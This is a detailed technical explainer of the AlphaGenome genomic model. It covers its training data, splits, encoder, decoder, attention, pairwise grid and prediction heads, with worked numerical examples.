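Thirty reads use the acceptor at the start of exon 2 and 10 skip it, so its usage is 30 / (30 + 10) = 0.75. The donor at the end of exon 2 has a usage of 28 / (28 + 10), or about 0.74. The donor at the end of exon 1 has a usage of 1 because no read skips it. The software leaves out duplicate reads and those with an uncertain alignment or uncertain letters.

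**Splice sites.** The third target gives each base one of five labels: donor or acceptor on the forward strand, donor or acceptor on the reverse strand, or none of these. In the example, four bases get a donor or acceptor label. The labels are the same for every tissue, so the table of modalities lists only four tracks, one for each kind of site. If liver cells include exon 2 and brain cells always skip it, the difference appears only in the usage values and junction counts.

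### Normalising contact maps by distance

The developers looked for contact maps at least as good as those used for two earlier models, Orca and Akita. They judged this partly by file size, requiring at least 7.74 gigabytes, the size of the smallest map used for Akita. File size is a crude guide to quality, although more sequencing tends to produce larger files. Each map also had to be available in 1,000 bp bins.

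Two stretches of DNA that are close together in the sequence touch far more often than two distant ones, simply because they are on the same short piece of the molecule. A model trained on raw contact counts could score well by learning little more than this. The developers therefore followed Orca's procedure, which first corrects for bins that yield more reads than others and smooths the sparse parts of the map. It then compares each value with the average for pairs the same distance apart:

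y(i, j) = log[(x(i, j) + ε) / (m(d) + ε)]

Here x(i, j) is the smoothed contact value for bins i and j, d is the distance between them, and m(d) is the average value at that distance. The constant ε equals the lowest of these averages. It prevents division by zero and keeps very small values from producing extreme results.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that pairs 20 kb apart have an average value of 0.05 and pairs 500 kb apart have an average of 0.001. A nearby pair with a value of 0.05 matches the average for its distance, so y is 0. A distant pair with a value of 0.003 has three times the average contact for its distance, so y is about 1.1 if ε is small enough to ignore. The nearby pair is about 17 times stronger in the raw map, but the distant pair has the higher value after normalisation, as it should if the DNA forms a loop there.

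Finally, the software converts the map to AlphaGenome's 2,048 bp bins. Each new bin's value is an average of the values in the 1,000 bp bins it overlaps, weighted by the amount of overlap.

### Keeping the test DNA separate

Avsec and Latysheva reused Borzoi's split between training and held-out DNA so that they could compare AlphaGenome with Borzoi on the same regions. The split divides each genome into eight sections: six for training, one for validation (checking progress during development), and one for the final test. The split has four versions, called folds, each with different sections held out, and AlphaGenome's developers trained separate models for each fold.

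Borzoi's split consists of intervals of about 196 kb. AlphaGenome needs a longer input, so the developers centred a 1 Mb window on the midpoint of each interval. This created a risk of leakage, in which DNA from the training set also appears in the test set. For example, if the midpoints of a training interval and a test interval are 900 kb apart, there is a gap of about 700 kb between the intervals, but their 1 Mb windows overlap by about 149 kb.

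A validation or test interval is dropped if its 1 Mb window overlaps any training window in the same fold. This removes some test data near the boundaries between sections, but it prevents the model from scoring well on the test by memorising measurements for the same piece of DNA.

The developers also trained "all-folds" models on all eight sections. This left no held-out reference DNA for testing track predictions, so they used these models only to predict the effects of mutations. The training data included the reference sequence around each mutation and its measured tracks, but no measurements for the mutated sequence.

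Google DeepMind has released the training, validation and test sets along with the model. The sets are very large, with about 320 million DNase-seq values for a single human window. The released windows include an extra 2,048 bp on each side to allow small random shifts during training. The release omits the GTEx data because of licensing restrictions, so nobody can repeat the full training from the released files alone. Users can add the GTEx data using the window coordinates in the files.

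### What the data lack

The most important gap in the training data is natural variation between people. GTEx contains RNA-seq from many individuals, but the processing averages them within each tissue and pairs the result with a single reference sequence. This removes the effects of individual variants. Suppose half of the donors carry two copies of a variant that reduces a gene's RNA from 100 units to 50, and the other half carry none. The averaged value is 75. If the reference genome lacks the variant, the model learns to predict 75 for a sequence that produces 100, and the training data don't include the sequence that produces 50.

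The same limitation probably contributed to the poor results when Enformer and other models predicted differences between people. Avsec and colleagues had not tested AlphaGenome on that task when the Nature paper appeared.

The training data also cover only two species, humans and mice. Other animals' genomes contain many sequences that neither has, and Avsec and colleagues suggest assaying more species because those measurements would let the model learn what the sequences do. They also note that their data and tests focus heavily on protein-coding genes, which leaves out much of the activity of genes for microRNAs and other noncoding RNAs.

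The developers deliberately left out most treated or otherwise perturbed cells. For RNA-seq, CAGE and ChIP-seq, they kept only untreated samples, to represent each cell type in its normal state. An enhancer that becomes active only when an immune cell encounters a bacterium may therefore show no signal in any track, and the model would have no data from which to learn to recognise it. Transcription factor ChIP-seq is a partial exception. The developers accepted genetically modified cells where necessary, because the most studied cell lines do not normally make some of the factors.

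Brad Bernstein, one of ENCODE's leaders, told the Broad Institute that there are no massive datasets on variation and perturbation in human cells. He would like experiments that introduce mutations across the whole genome in individual cell types. Ardlie wants data that follow cells through development and the course of a disease, rather than only at its end. Much of what is missing has never been measured, so better filtering of existing data cannot fill these gaps.

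The first AlphaGenome learned only from bulk assays, which measure many cells together. If a rare cell type makes up 1% of a tissue sample, its pattern of gene activity is easily lost in the average. AlphaGenome 2 addresses this with 3,977 tracks from single-cell experiments, which measure cells individually before software combines the data from cells of the same type. Gayoso and colleagues also added data on DNA methylation, a chemical tag on the DNA. They still trained the model's sequence predictions on the human and mouse reference genomes, so the new data add many more cell types but no differences in DNA between individuals.

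## The encoder and decoder: from single bases to 128-base bins and back

Avsec and Latysheva divide AlphaGenome's network into five parts, which share about 450 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

| Part | What it does | Share | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence encoder | Shortens the input to 8,192 positions | 20% | 90 million |
| Transformer | Passes information between those positions | 28% | 126 million |
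| Pairwise blocks | Represent pairs of positions, mainly for contact maps | 15% | 68 million |
| Sequence decoder | Restores single-base resolution | 25% | 113 million |
| Output embeddings and heads | Produce the predicted tracks | 12% | 54 million |

The encoder and decoder consist of convolutions, so they handle local patterns and leave distant ones to the transformer.

The preprint describes all this in pseudocode, a simplified form of the program, which contains a few misprints. Outside researchers have since rewritten the released model in PyTorch, another software framework, as alphagenome-pytorch. Genomicsxai's *Porting AlphaGenome to PyTorch*, from March 2026, reports that each layer's output matches that of Google DeepMind's own program to within a relative error of 0.00001. The PyTorch version also loads the released parameters, which would not fit into layers of the wrong size,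 so it is a good check on the shapes given here. These shapes all belong to the first AlphaGenome.

### Seven halvings

The input is a grid with 1,048,576 rows, one for each base, and 4 columns, one for each letter. Each row has a 1 in the column for its letter and 0 in the others, so A becomes 1, 0, 0, 0 and C becomes 0, 1, 0, 0. This format is called one-hot encoding.

The first layer is a convolution of width 15 with 768 filters. Each filter has 60 weights (15 positions times 4 letters) and computes a score at every base, so the grid becomes 1,048,576 by 768. The 768 scores, or channels, at each base are its first embedding. A second convolution, of width 5, combines the scores of neighbouring bases.

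The encoder then halves the length by max pooling, which takes positions in pairs and keeps the larger value in each channel. If a channel holds 0, 9, 2 and 1 at four neighbouring positions, pooling leaves 9 and 2. Six more stages each apply two convolutions of width 5, add 128 channels and pool again.

| Bases per position | Positions | Channels | DNA that each position draws on |
|---|---|---|---|
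| 1 | 1,048,576 | 768 | 19 bp |
| 2 | 524,288 | 896 | 36 bp |
| 4 | 262,144 | 1,024 | 70 bp |
| 8 | 131,072 | 1,152 | 138 bp |
| 16 | 65,536 | 1,280 | 274 bp |
| 32 | 32,768 | 1,408 | 546 bp |
| 64 | 16,384 | 1,536 | 1,090 bp |
| 128 | 8,192 | 1,536 | 1,154 bp |

The last row goes to the transformer. The encoder also stores a copy of each of the other seven rows, taken just before pooling, for the decoder.

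The number of channels increases as the number of positions decreases, because each position has to summarise more DNA. The representation still shrinks, from 805 million numbers at single-base resolution to 12.6 million in 128 bp bins.

The filter weights in these layers add up to about 90 million, which agrees with the 20% share in the preprint. The stages at 1 bp and 2 bp hold only about 12% of the encoder's weights but account for just over half of its multiplications, because the program applies every filter at every position and these stages have the most positions.

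### Inside a convolution block

Apart from the first layer, every convolution in the encoder and decoder is part of a convolution block, which rescales its input, applies a function called GELU, and then performs the convolution.

GELU leaves large positive values almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones close to zero. Without a nonlinear function like this between them, two convolutions in a row would be equivalent to a single wider convolution, so adding layers would widen the filters without letting the network represent more complicated rules, such as two motifs mattering only when both are present.

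The rescaling step keeps channels on comparable scales. Avsec and Latysheva use a variant of batch normalisation, a standard technique, which they call RMS batch normalisation:

y = γ · x / √v + β

Here x is a value in one channel, v is that channel's variance, and γ and β are a scale and an offset that the network learns. If the variance is 400, a value of 30 becomes 1.5 before γ and β are applied. This version doesn't subtract the channel's average, as ordinary batch normalisation does.

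During training, the program keeps a running estimate of v, weighting the old estimate 90% and the latest value 10%. After training, it uses the final estimate for every input. This helps predict variant effects because a mutation cannot change the scale that the network applies to the rest of the window.

Weight standardisation does a similar job for the filters. Before using a filter, the program adjusts its weights, as alphagenome-pytorch's *Source code for alphagenome_pytorch.convolutions* sets out:

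ŵ = s · (w − μ) / √(n · σ²)

In this formula, μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the filter's weights, n is the number of weights, and s is a learned scale. A width-5 filter over 768 channels has 3,840 weights, but four are enough to show the effect. Weights of 1, 2, 3 and 6 have a mean of 3 and a variance of 3.5, so with s equal to 1 they become −0.53, −0.27, 0 and 0.80. The squares of the new weights add up to 1. Weights of 10, 20, 30 and 60 would give the same result, so multiplying all of a filter's weights by the same positive number does not make its output larger, but raising s does. Avsec and Latysheva found that this kept the size of the values stable from layer to layer.

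Finally, a residual connection adds each block's input to its output, so the block only has to learn a correction to what it receives. This also makes deep networks easier to train, because the signal that adjusts the early layers has a direct path back through the additions. Where a stage increases the number of channels by 128, the program pads the input with 128 channels of zeros to match the output.

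### How far the convolutions reach

A filter of width 5 takes in two positions on either side of its centre. At single-base resolution that is 2 bp each way, but at 64 bp per position it is 128 bp. Most of the encoder's reach therefore comes from its last few stages. The width-15 layer contributes 7 bp on each side, the next convolution 2 bp, and each of the six later stages four positions:

7 + 2 + 4 × (2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64) = 513

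Each 128 bp bin thus draws on 513 bp beyond each end, the figure Avsec and Latysheva give. Including the bin itself, that is 1,154 bp, slightly more than DeepSEA's whole input in 2015.

For some tasks this local view is enough. *AlphaGenome Encoder*, a set of models adapted from AlphaGenome, skips the transformer and uses a small prediction layer trained directly on the encoder's output. The models predict the results of reporter assays, which test how strongly short pieces of DNA drive a gene. This approach reportedly needed much less computation than the full model and was more accurate. Reporter assays take the DNA out of its normal surroundings, so there is no distant sequence for the transformer to use. The result is evidence that the encoder's features are useful by themselves, but it has little bearing on predictions for genes in their natural place.

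### Back to single bases

The transformer returns a grid of the same shape, 8,192 by 1,536, in which each position also carries information from elsewhere in the window. The decoder then brings this grid back to single-base resolution in seven stages, passing through the same resolutions as the encoder. Borzoi's decoder stopped after two stages, at 32 bp.

Each stage has four steps. These are the steps for the last stage, from 2 bp to 1 bp:

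1. Apply a convolution block of width 5 to the 524,288 positions, reducing their channels from 896 to 768 to match the stored encoder features. The residual connection drops the surplus 128 channels.
2. Copy each position so that there are 1,048,576, and multiply all the values by a learned number, which starts at 0.9.
3. Pass the stored single-base features through a convolution block of width 1, and add the result. A filter of width 1 can recombine the channels at a base but does not mix neighbouring bases, so every feature stays exactly where it was.
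4. Apply another convolution block of width 5 to blend the two sources.

The third step is the U-Net's skip connection. It links two distant parts of the network, the encoder and the decoder, whereas a residual connection bridges a single block.

The decoder has more parameters than the encoder because of the extra width-1 layers and because it starts with the widest grids. Its convolutions also extend the reach a little, so a single-base output depends on about 760 bp of the transformer's grid on either side, by the same kind of calculation as before.

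### A splice site inside a bin

Suppose a 128 bp bin contains the last 50 bases of an exon and the first 78 bases of an intron. In a liver RNA-seq track, coverage is about 33 over the exon and 0 over the intron, so the average for the bin is about 13. A model with 128 bp output only has to predict that average, while AlphaGenome has to predict 50 values near 33 followed by 78 near 0.

The 128 bp embedding is poor at locating the exact boundary between an exon and an intron. A filter that matches the donor motif, the pattern at the start of an intron, may produce a high value at base 51. That value can survive all seven rounds of pooling, but each round discards which of the two positions it came from. The transformer can add information from the gene's promoter that is relevant to how active the gene is in liver. If the decoder then only copied the embedding 128 times, all 128 bases would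 get the same prediction.

The stored features supply the missing location. At single-base resolution, the feature at each position draws on 19 letters, enough to cover the donor motif of about nine. The letters GT, which begin nearly every intron, would not be enough on their own to identify the site, because a random stretch of 128 bases contains about eight GTs. Features stored at 2 bp, 4 bp and coarser resolutions draw on progressively more of the surrounding sequence. The decoder can combine a precise local signal, such as a strong donor motif, with a broad one, such as an active gene in liver, to place the drop in coverage between bases 50 and 51.

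This matters even more for mutations. If a mutation destroys the donor site at base 51 and the cell uses one at base 55 instead, the bin still contains one strong donor site. Its pooled value may hardly change, but the high value in the stored features moves by four positions.

In principle, a network could work without skip connections. The 128 bp embedding has 12 numbers for every base it covers, so the encoder could learn to record the location in some of them. The decoder could learn to recover it, because the two copies of a position have different neighbours, so a convolution can give them different values. But the network would have to learn such a code for every kind of fine detail and preserve it through the whole transformer. Skip connections avoid this by carrying the detail to the decoder uncompressed.

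It is uncertain how much accuracy the skip connections add to AlphaGenome. In the ablations in the Nature paper, Avsec and colleagues varied the resolution of the training data, the input length, the mix of modalities, and the use of several models together, but not the skip connections. The reasons to expect a benefit are the argument above and the long record of U-Nets in other fields.

### The two embeddings behind the tracks

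AlphaGenome makes its track predictions from two sets of embeddings, one at 128 bp and one at 1 bp. (Contact maps use a third, from the pairwise blocks.)

For the 128 bp embeddings, the network uses the transformer's output directly, without the decoder. A linear layer, which computes weighted sums of the channels at each position, expands this output from 1,536 channels to 3,072. For the 1 bp embeddings, another linear layer expands the decoder's output from 768 channels to 1,536. The network then reduces the finished 128 bp embeddings to 1,536 channels, repeats each one 128 times, and adds the result to the expanded decoder output. alphagenome-pytorch's *Source code for alphagenome_pytorch.embeddings* uses the same sizes.

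Coarse information reaches the single-base embeddings both gradually, through the decoder's seven stages, and directly, through this last addition. The direct route probably makes it easier to predict values that are roughly constant over a long stretch, such as the overall level of a gene's RNA, because the decoder does not have to carry them through 14 convolution blocks.

Having two sets of embeddings also reduces computation. The model can compute the ChIP-seq tracks, which need only 128 bp bins, from 25 million numbers instead of the 1.6 billion in the single-base embeddings.

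The encoder uses the same filters for human and mouse DNA. The network first uses the species between the encoder and the transformer, where it adds a learned list of 1,536 numbers to every position. There is one list for human and one for mouse. The network adds further species-specific numbers to each set of output embeddings. The preprint's pseudocode gives the length of the first list as 1,535, but this must be a misprint, because each position has 1,536 channels and the lengths have to match. alphagenome-pytorch's *Source code for alphagenome_pytorch.heads* sets the width at 1,536.

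### The edges of the window

AlphaGenome predicts tracks for all 1,048,576 bases of its window, whereas Enformer discarded 40,960 bp at each end of its window and predicted tracks only for the central 114,688 bp.

This is convenient for studying mutations. With Enformer, a window centred on a mutation gave predictions only for DNA within about 57 kb of it, so the user had to move the window to cover a gene 80 kb away. An AlphaGenome window centred on the mutation gives predictions for every gene within 524 kb.

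The drawback is that context becomes lopsided towards the edges. Only a base in the middle has 524 kb on both sides, and the first base has nothing to its left. If a mutation lies at the centre and the gene of interest is 400 kb to its right, the model has only 124 kb beyond the gene and cannot account for an enhancer 200 kb beyond it. Comparing the reference and mutated predictions probably removes some of the error, since both lack the enhancer, but it would not help if the mutation's effect depended on that enhancer.

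Most bases in the window still have more surrounding sequence than the bases Enformer predicted. About 92% of AlphaGenome's predicted bases have at least 40,960 bp on each side, which was Enformer's minimum.

The convolutions cause a separate, much smaller-scale problem at the ends of the input. A width-5 filter centred on the first position extends two positions past the start of the sequence. AlphaGenome fills these positions with zeros, which is called "same" padding because it keeps the output the same length as the input. The zeros directly affect roughly the outermost 1.3 kb at each end, counting the reach of both the encoder and the decoder. Training includes these regions, so the network can learn to allow for the zeros, but it can't recover the missing DNA.

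Users can avoid most edge problems by putting the region they care about near the centre. Those who start with a short region should extend it with the real neighbouring sequence. The software for AlphaGenome 2 adds that sequence automatically when a user resizes an interval, according to Google DeepMind's *FAQs*.

Predicting a whole chromosome is harder because it takes many windows, and every join between them falls at an edge. Overlapping the windows and keeping only the central part of each solves this but requires more computation. alphagenome-pytorch's *Full Chromosome Prediction* describes a setting that crops both ends of each window. Cropping 32,768 bp from each end of a 131,072 bp window keeps the central half. The default is to crop nothing.

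## The transformer and pairwise blocks: linking distant stretches of DNA

At the end of the encoder, the embedding at each of the 8,192 positions summarises 128 bp of DNA plus 513 bp on either side. This is far too little to connect an enhancer to a promoter 200 kb away. Suppose the promoter is in the middle of the window, at position 4,096 (counting from 0), and the enhancer is 1,563 positions to its left, at position 2,533. Neither embedding contains any information about the other's DNA. Connecting them with further convolutions of width 5 would take about 780 more layers, because each layer would carry information only two positions.

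Attention connects the promoter and enhancer in a single layer. The first AlphaGenome model passes the 8,192 positions through nine transformer blocks. It also maintains a pairwise representation, a coarser 512 by 512 grid with a cell for every pair of 2,048 bp bins. The promoter falls in bin 256 and the enhancer in bin 158, 98 bins away.

### One round of attention

In each transformer block, an attention layer moves information between positions. A two-layer network then processes each position separately, expanding its 1,536 channels to 3,072 and reducing them back to 1,536. Both the attention layer and the network have residual connections, as the convolution blocks do.

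For the attention layer, the network computes three lists of numbers from each position's embedding: a query, a key and a value. The query of one position and the key of another determine how strongly the first draws on the second, and the value is the information that passes between them. AlphaGenome does this eight times in parallel, in eight "heads". Avsec and Latysheva give the calculation in pseudocode, which amounts to four lines of algebra for head h:

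s_h(i, j) = q_h(i) · k(j) / √128 + b_h(i, j)

a_h(i, j) = 5 · tanh(s_h(i, j) / 5)

w_h(i, j) = exp(a_h(i, j)) / Σ_m exp(a_h(i, m))

y_h(i) = Σ_j w_h(i, j) · v(j)

The first line scores how well the query of position i matches the key of position j. The query and key are lists of 128 numbers each, and the dot multiplies them number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by √128 keeps the score from growing with the length of the lists. The last term, b, is a bias from the pairwise grid. The third line turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 over all 8,192 positions, and the fourth uses those weights to mix the values. In the example, i is the promoter and j is the enhancer.

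The second line is a soft limit. It barely changes small scores and shrinks large ones, so that 1 becomes 0.99, 3 becomes 2.69 and 10 becomes 4.82. Every score stays between −5 and 5, so the largest weight in a head is at most e^10, or about 22,000, times the smallest. Even if the enhancer scored close to 5 and every other position close to −5, the enhancer would receive about 73% of the promoter's attention. If the other positions scored 0, it would receive only 1.8%, which is still about 146 times an equal share. The limit probably helps keep training stable, because a head that puts all its weight on one position gets almost no signal about whether another would have been better.

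A single round of attention is enough to bring information from the enhancer to the promoter, but many predictions need more than one. RNA-seq coverage appears at a gene's exons, and the last exon may lie 150 kb beyond the promoter. One block can carry information from the enhancer to the promoter, and a later block can carry it from the promoter to the exon. A mutation in the enhancer directly changes the embeddings of about nine positions around the enhancer. Attention can then carry the effect along the same path and change the predictions at every exon of the gene.

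The model runs these steps once for all tissues, because the first AlphaGenome takes only the DNA and the species as inputs. The attention weights are therefore the same for liver and brain, even if the enhancer is active in liver but not in brain. The values passed to the promoter have to include that difference, so that the output layers can raise the liver track without changing the brain track.

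### Eight queries, one key and one value

In standard attention, each head has its own queries, keys and values. AlphaGenome uses multi-query attention, which needs less computation because each position has eight queries, one for each head, but only one key and one value. The key has 128 numbers and the value has 192. Every head mixes the same values with different weights, and the network joins the eight results into a list of 8 × 192 = 1,536 numbers, which matches the number of channels.

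The most obvious saving is in parameters. Computing one key and one value from 1,536 channels takes about 0.5 million weights per block, while computing eight of each would take 3.9 million. Over nine blocks, this saves about 31 million weights, equal to a quarter of the transformer's 126 million.

The saving in communication may matter more. During training, eight processor cores each hold one eighth of the window. To compute attention for its own positions, each core needs the keys and values from all the others, but it doesn't have to send its queries. Sharing keys and values across heads reduces them to 2.6 million numbers per block for the full window, compared with 21 million if each head had its own.

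Sharing does not reduce the number of attention weights. Each block still has eight grids of 67 million weights, which makes 4.8 billion across the whole transformer. This is why attention runs on 128 bp positions and not on single bases. Sharing also makes the heads less flexible. One head might help find enhancers and another might help find the other end of an intron, but both have to compare their queries with the same 128 numbers at each position.

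### Representing distance by rotation

Apart from the bias, the formula above doesn't account for order, so an enhancer at 20 kb and an identical one at 200 kb would get the same weight. The tutorial *Positional encoding (RoPE)* shows the same problem in text, where a model without position information can't distinguish "cat sat on mat" from "mat sat on cat".

AlphaGenome uses rotary position embeddings, a method common in language models. The network treats the 128 numbers of each query and key as 64 pairs, and each pair as a point on a plane. It rotates each point around the origin by an angle equal to the position number times a fixed frequency. The product of a query and a key then depends on the difference between their angles, and therefore on the distance between their positions. Moving the promoter and the enhancer together by 1,000 positions would not change this product.

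Each of the 64 pairs has its own frequency. For pair m, counting from 0, the documentation of the software library Edifice gives the standard formula, which for 128 numbers is:

f(m) = base^(−2m/128)

The base was originally 10,000. AlphaGenome uses a different formula:

f(m) = 1 / (m + 8,129^(m/63))

The 8,129 is 8,192 − 64 + 1, which makes the slowest frequency exactly 1/8,192. The pair with that frequency turns by about one radian (57 degrees) over the full window.

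The formulas differ in the distance over which a pair turns by one radian, 1/f(m). In the standard version, the first four distances are 1, 1.15, 1.33 and 1.54 positions, so many pairs turn at nearly the same rate. Adding m to the denominator spreads these distances out to 1, 2.15, 3.33 and 4.54. For the slowest-turning pairs, the added m makes almost no difference.

| Distance for one radian of rotation | Pairs, standard formula | Pairs, AlphaGenome |
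|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 positions (up to 1.3 kb) | 16 | 8 |
| 10 to 100 positions (1.3 to 13 kb) | 16 | 22 |
| 100 to 1,000 positions (13 to 128 kb) | 16 | 18 |
| Over 1,000 positions (over 128 kb) | 16 | 16 |

Avsec and Latysheva say the change reduces the density of frequencies for short distances. They consider it especially relevant to splice junctions, which often span thousands of bases and whose prediction also uses these rotations. It makes sense in the transformer too, because the convolutions have already handled most patterns shorter than about 1 kb. But most of the freed pairs went to distances of 1.3 to 13 kb, and the number suited to the longest distances stayed the same. Some language models instead adapt to long inputs by raising the base. Qwen3.5, for example, uses a base of 10 million, which slows the rotation of nearly all the pairs.

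Pair 48, which turns by one radian per 1,001 positions, clearly separates the enhancer's distance of 200 kb from a distance of 20 kb. If the query and key point in the same direction before rotation, this pair's contribution to the score is the cosine of the angle between them afterwards. At 20 kb, or 156 positions, the angle is 0.16 radians and the cosine is 0.99. At 200 kb, or 1,563 positions, the angle is 1.56 radians and the cosine is 0.01. The fastest pair makes almost 249 full turns over 200 kb, so its cosine is of little use for telling long distances apart, although it can separate neighbouring positions.

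The precision of the arithmetic limits how exactly the rotations encode position. AlphaGenome PyTorch's *Source code for alphagenome_pytorch.attention* notes that the rotations use the bfloat16 number format in mixed-precision mode, matching Google DeepMind's own program. This format keeps only about eight binary digits, so it rounds position numbers between 2,048 and 4,096 to multiples of 16 and higher ones to multiples of 32. The enhancer's 2,533 becomes 2,528, which puts it 640 bp too far from the promoter. That error hardly matters at 200 kb, but rounding has a larger effect at short range. In the right half of the window, groups of about 32 neighbouring positions get the same rotation, so the network can distinguish them only by their content.

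### Building the grid of pairs

The pairwise representation holds 128 numbers for each pair of bins. Its main purpose is to predict contact maps. A grid at the transformer's own resolution would have 67 million cells and need about 17 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Using 2,048 bp bins reduces this to 262,144 cells and 67 megabytes.

AlphaGenome updates the grid five times, as follows:

1. **Pool.** The network averages each group of 16 neighbouring positions, turning 8,192 positions of 128 bp into 512 bins of 2,048 bp, and rescales the result. The enhancer's bin is the average of positions 2,528 to 2,543.
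2. **Compare the bins.** It computes 32 queries and 32 keys for every bin, each with 128 numbers. Multiplying the queries of one bin by the keys of another gives 32 scores for the pair.
3. **Add distance.** It adjusts each score by a term that depends on how far apart the bins are and in which direction.
4. **Expand to 128 numbers.** A linear layer turns the 32 scores into 128 numbers. The network then adds 128 numbers computed from the first bin alone and 128 from the second alone. After the first update, it adds the result to the existing grid.
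5. **Attend along the rows.** Each cell draws information from the other cells in its row.
6. **Process each cell.** A two-layer network expands the 128 numbers to 256 and reduces them again.

Steps 2 and 3 together compute:

c_h(i, j) = q_h(i) · k_h(j) + ½ [(q_h(i) + β_h) · p_h(j − i) + (k_h(j) + γ_h) · p_h(i − j)]

Here i and j are bins, β and γ are learned lists of numbers, and p is a list that represents the distance. Because the bins' queries and keys multiply p, the same distance can have different effects for different kinds of DNA. For instance, the network could learn that distance matters less for two bins with the motifs typical of the ends of a DNA loop. This step keeps all 32 scores as a description of the pair, whereas the transformer converts its scores into weights.

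The network computes p from 32 distance thresholds, which are close together at short range and widely spaced at long range. Each threshold gives a 1 if the two bins are closer than the threshold distance and a 0 otherwise. A second set of 32 features repeats these values with a plus or minus sign to show direction. The promoter and the enhancer are 98 bins apart, so nine thresholds give a 1 and 23 give a 0. Any distance from 92 to 107 bins gives the same values, so at this point the grid records only that the enhancer is roughly 190 to 220 kb to the left. The features are much more exact at short range, and only a bin paired with itself meets the first threshold.

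### Why only the rows

Row 256 of the grid pairs the promoter's bin with each of the 512 bins in the window. In step 5, the cell for the promoter and the enhancer can draw on any cell in this row. If the row also shows a strong enhancer much closer to the promoter, the network can account for it when describing the distant one. Each cell needs only one query, one key and one value, of 128 numbers each. The calculation still produces 134 million weights, because each of the 262,144 cells attends to all 512 cells in its row.

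Avsec and Latysheva also tried attention along the columns, which would let the promoter–enhancer cell use information from every pair that involves the enhancer, but it did not improve accuracy. They think this is because the network averages each cell with its mirror image before predicting contact maps, which makes the grid symmetrical. The mirror image of the promoter–enhancer cell lies in row 158, which contains all of the enhancer's pairs, so the average already includes the information that column attention would have added.

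Column attention was also slower, particularly when several cores shared the work. The training program splits the grid by rows, so all 512 cells of a row sit on one core, while each column is spread across all eight.

The symmetry argument applies fully only to contact maps. The transformer also uses the grid, but before the averaging, when the promoter–enhancer cell and its mirror image can still differ.

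### From the grid back to the transformer

The nine transformer blocks are numbered 0 to 8. The model updates the grid just before the attention layer in blocks 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the other blocks reuse the most recent grid.

The first pairwise update uses only the encoder's local features. It can encode that one bin looks like a promoter, that another looks like an enhancer, and how far apart they are. By the last update, the embeddings have been through eight rounds of attention, so the description of a pair can also reflect other DNA in the window.

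A linear layer reduces the 128 numbers in each cell to eight values, one for each head, which serve as the bias in the attention formula. The network then copies each value across a block of 16 by 16 position pairs to match the transformer's resolution. The promoter's bin covers positions 4,096 to 4,111 and the enhancer's covers 2,528 to 2,543, so all 256 pairs between them get the same bias in a given head. The copying expands 2.1 million values to 537 million.

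Suppose the promoter's query and the enhancer's key give a score of 2 in one head, and all other positions score 0. Without a bias, the enhancer gets about 0.08% of the promoter's attention, compared with 0.012% if attention were split equally among all positions. If the grid adds 1.5 for the enhancer's bin, the score rises to 3.5, the soft limit reduces it to 3.02, and the enhancer's share triples to 0.25%. The other 15 positions in the bin get the same bias, which raises their shares to about 0.05% each. The bias can therefore direct the promoter's attention to the right 2,048 bp, but an enhancer may cover only a few of the 16 positions there, and the match between queries and keys has to distinguish it from the rest.

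Contact-map data could therefore improve the other predictions. Training on contact maps (through a loss described with the prediction heads) adjusts the grid to represent which stretches of DNA tend to meet, and the bias passes this information to the positions used to predict RNA-seq and histone-mark tracks. Training also adjusts the grid to reduce errors in those tracks, so the bias need not correspond to physical contact and may encode whatever pairing of bins helps predict them. Avsec and colleagues did not remove the bias in any of the ablations in the Nature paper, so how much it helps is unknown.

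### The likeness to AlphaFold 2

Avsec and Latysheva compare the attention bias to techniques in AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's earlier model for predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins. AlphaFold 2 also maintains a grid, with a cell for every pair of amino acids in a protein, and adds a bias from that grid to its attention scores. The approach suits both problems because parts of a folded molecule can be close together in space even when they are far apart in the sequence.

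AlphaFold 2's grid has an entry for each pair of amino acids, whereas each entry in AlphaGenome's grid covers 2,048 bp by 2,048 bp. The models also refine their grids differently. AlphaFold 2 attends along both rows and columns, and it uses "triangle" updates to relate each pair to a third amino acid. These updates help because the distances among any three points in one structure must be geometrically consistent. AlphaGenome has no triangle updates. A contact map averages over many cells in which the DNA folds differently, so its values need not fit a single shape.

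## The prediction heads and their loss functions

The network's trunk (the encoder, transformer, pairwise blocks and decoder) turns a megabase of DNA into three sets of embeddings, which prediction heads convert into tracks. Each head has a loss function, which measures how far its predictions are from the laboratory data and so determines which errors the network learns to avoid.

| Modality | Embeddings used | Head | Loss |
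|---|---|---|---|
| RNA-seq, CAGE, PRO-cap, DNase-seq, ATAC-seq | 1 bp and 128 bp | Linear layer, softplus | Poisson and multinomial |
| Histone marks, transcription factor binding | 128 bp | Linear layer, softplus | Poisson and multinomial |
| Contact maps | Pairs of 2,048 bp bins | Linear layer | Mean squared error |
| Splice sites | 1 bp | Linear layer, softmax | Cross-entropy |
| Splice site usage | 1 bp | Linear layer, sigmoid | Binary cross-entropy |
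| Splice junctions | 1 bp, at splice sites only | Products of donor and acceptor embeddings | Cross-entropy and Poisson |

These are the heads of the first AlphaGenome, as Avsec and Latysheva describe them. Each of the five modalities in the top row has two heads, one per resolution, and both contribute to the loss. The 128 bp head probably helps train the transformer, because its gradients reach the transformer without passing through the decoder.

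### One linear layer per modality

Most heads are a single linear layer followed by a fixed function. For the liver DNase-seq track, the layer has 1,536 weights and a constant. At each base, it multiplies each number in the embedding by its corresponding weight, then adds up the results and the constant.

An embedding with only three numbers per base might be 2, 0.5 and 1. If the liver track's weights are 1, −2 and 0.5, the result is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. If the brain track's weights are −1, 2 and 0.5, the same embedding gives −2 + 1 + 0.5 = −0.5. The results differ because each track has its own weights.

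A head of this kind applies the same weights at every position and uses no information from neighbouring positions. It can't recognise a motif or connect an enhancer to a gene, so the trunk must do both and record the results in the embedding. If the trunk has not encoded a difference between liver and brain, no choice of head weights can recover it. Based on the layer sizes in the alphagenome-pytorch code, the heads for all 5,930 human tracks have about 21 million parameters in total, less than 5% of the model's 450 million.

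This design makes it easy to add new outputs. To compare AlphaGenome with Borzoi on Borzoi's data, Avsec and Latysheva added a head that combines the 1 bp embeddings into 32 bp ones and predicts 7,611 human and 2,608 mouse tracks. They then trained the enlarged model further, so the comparison doesn't show how well a new linear layer would work on an unchanged trunk.

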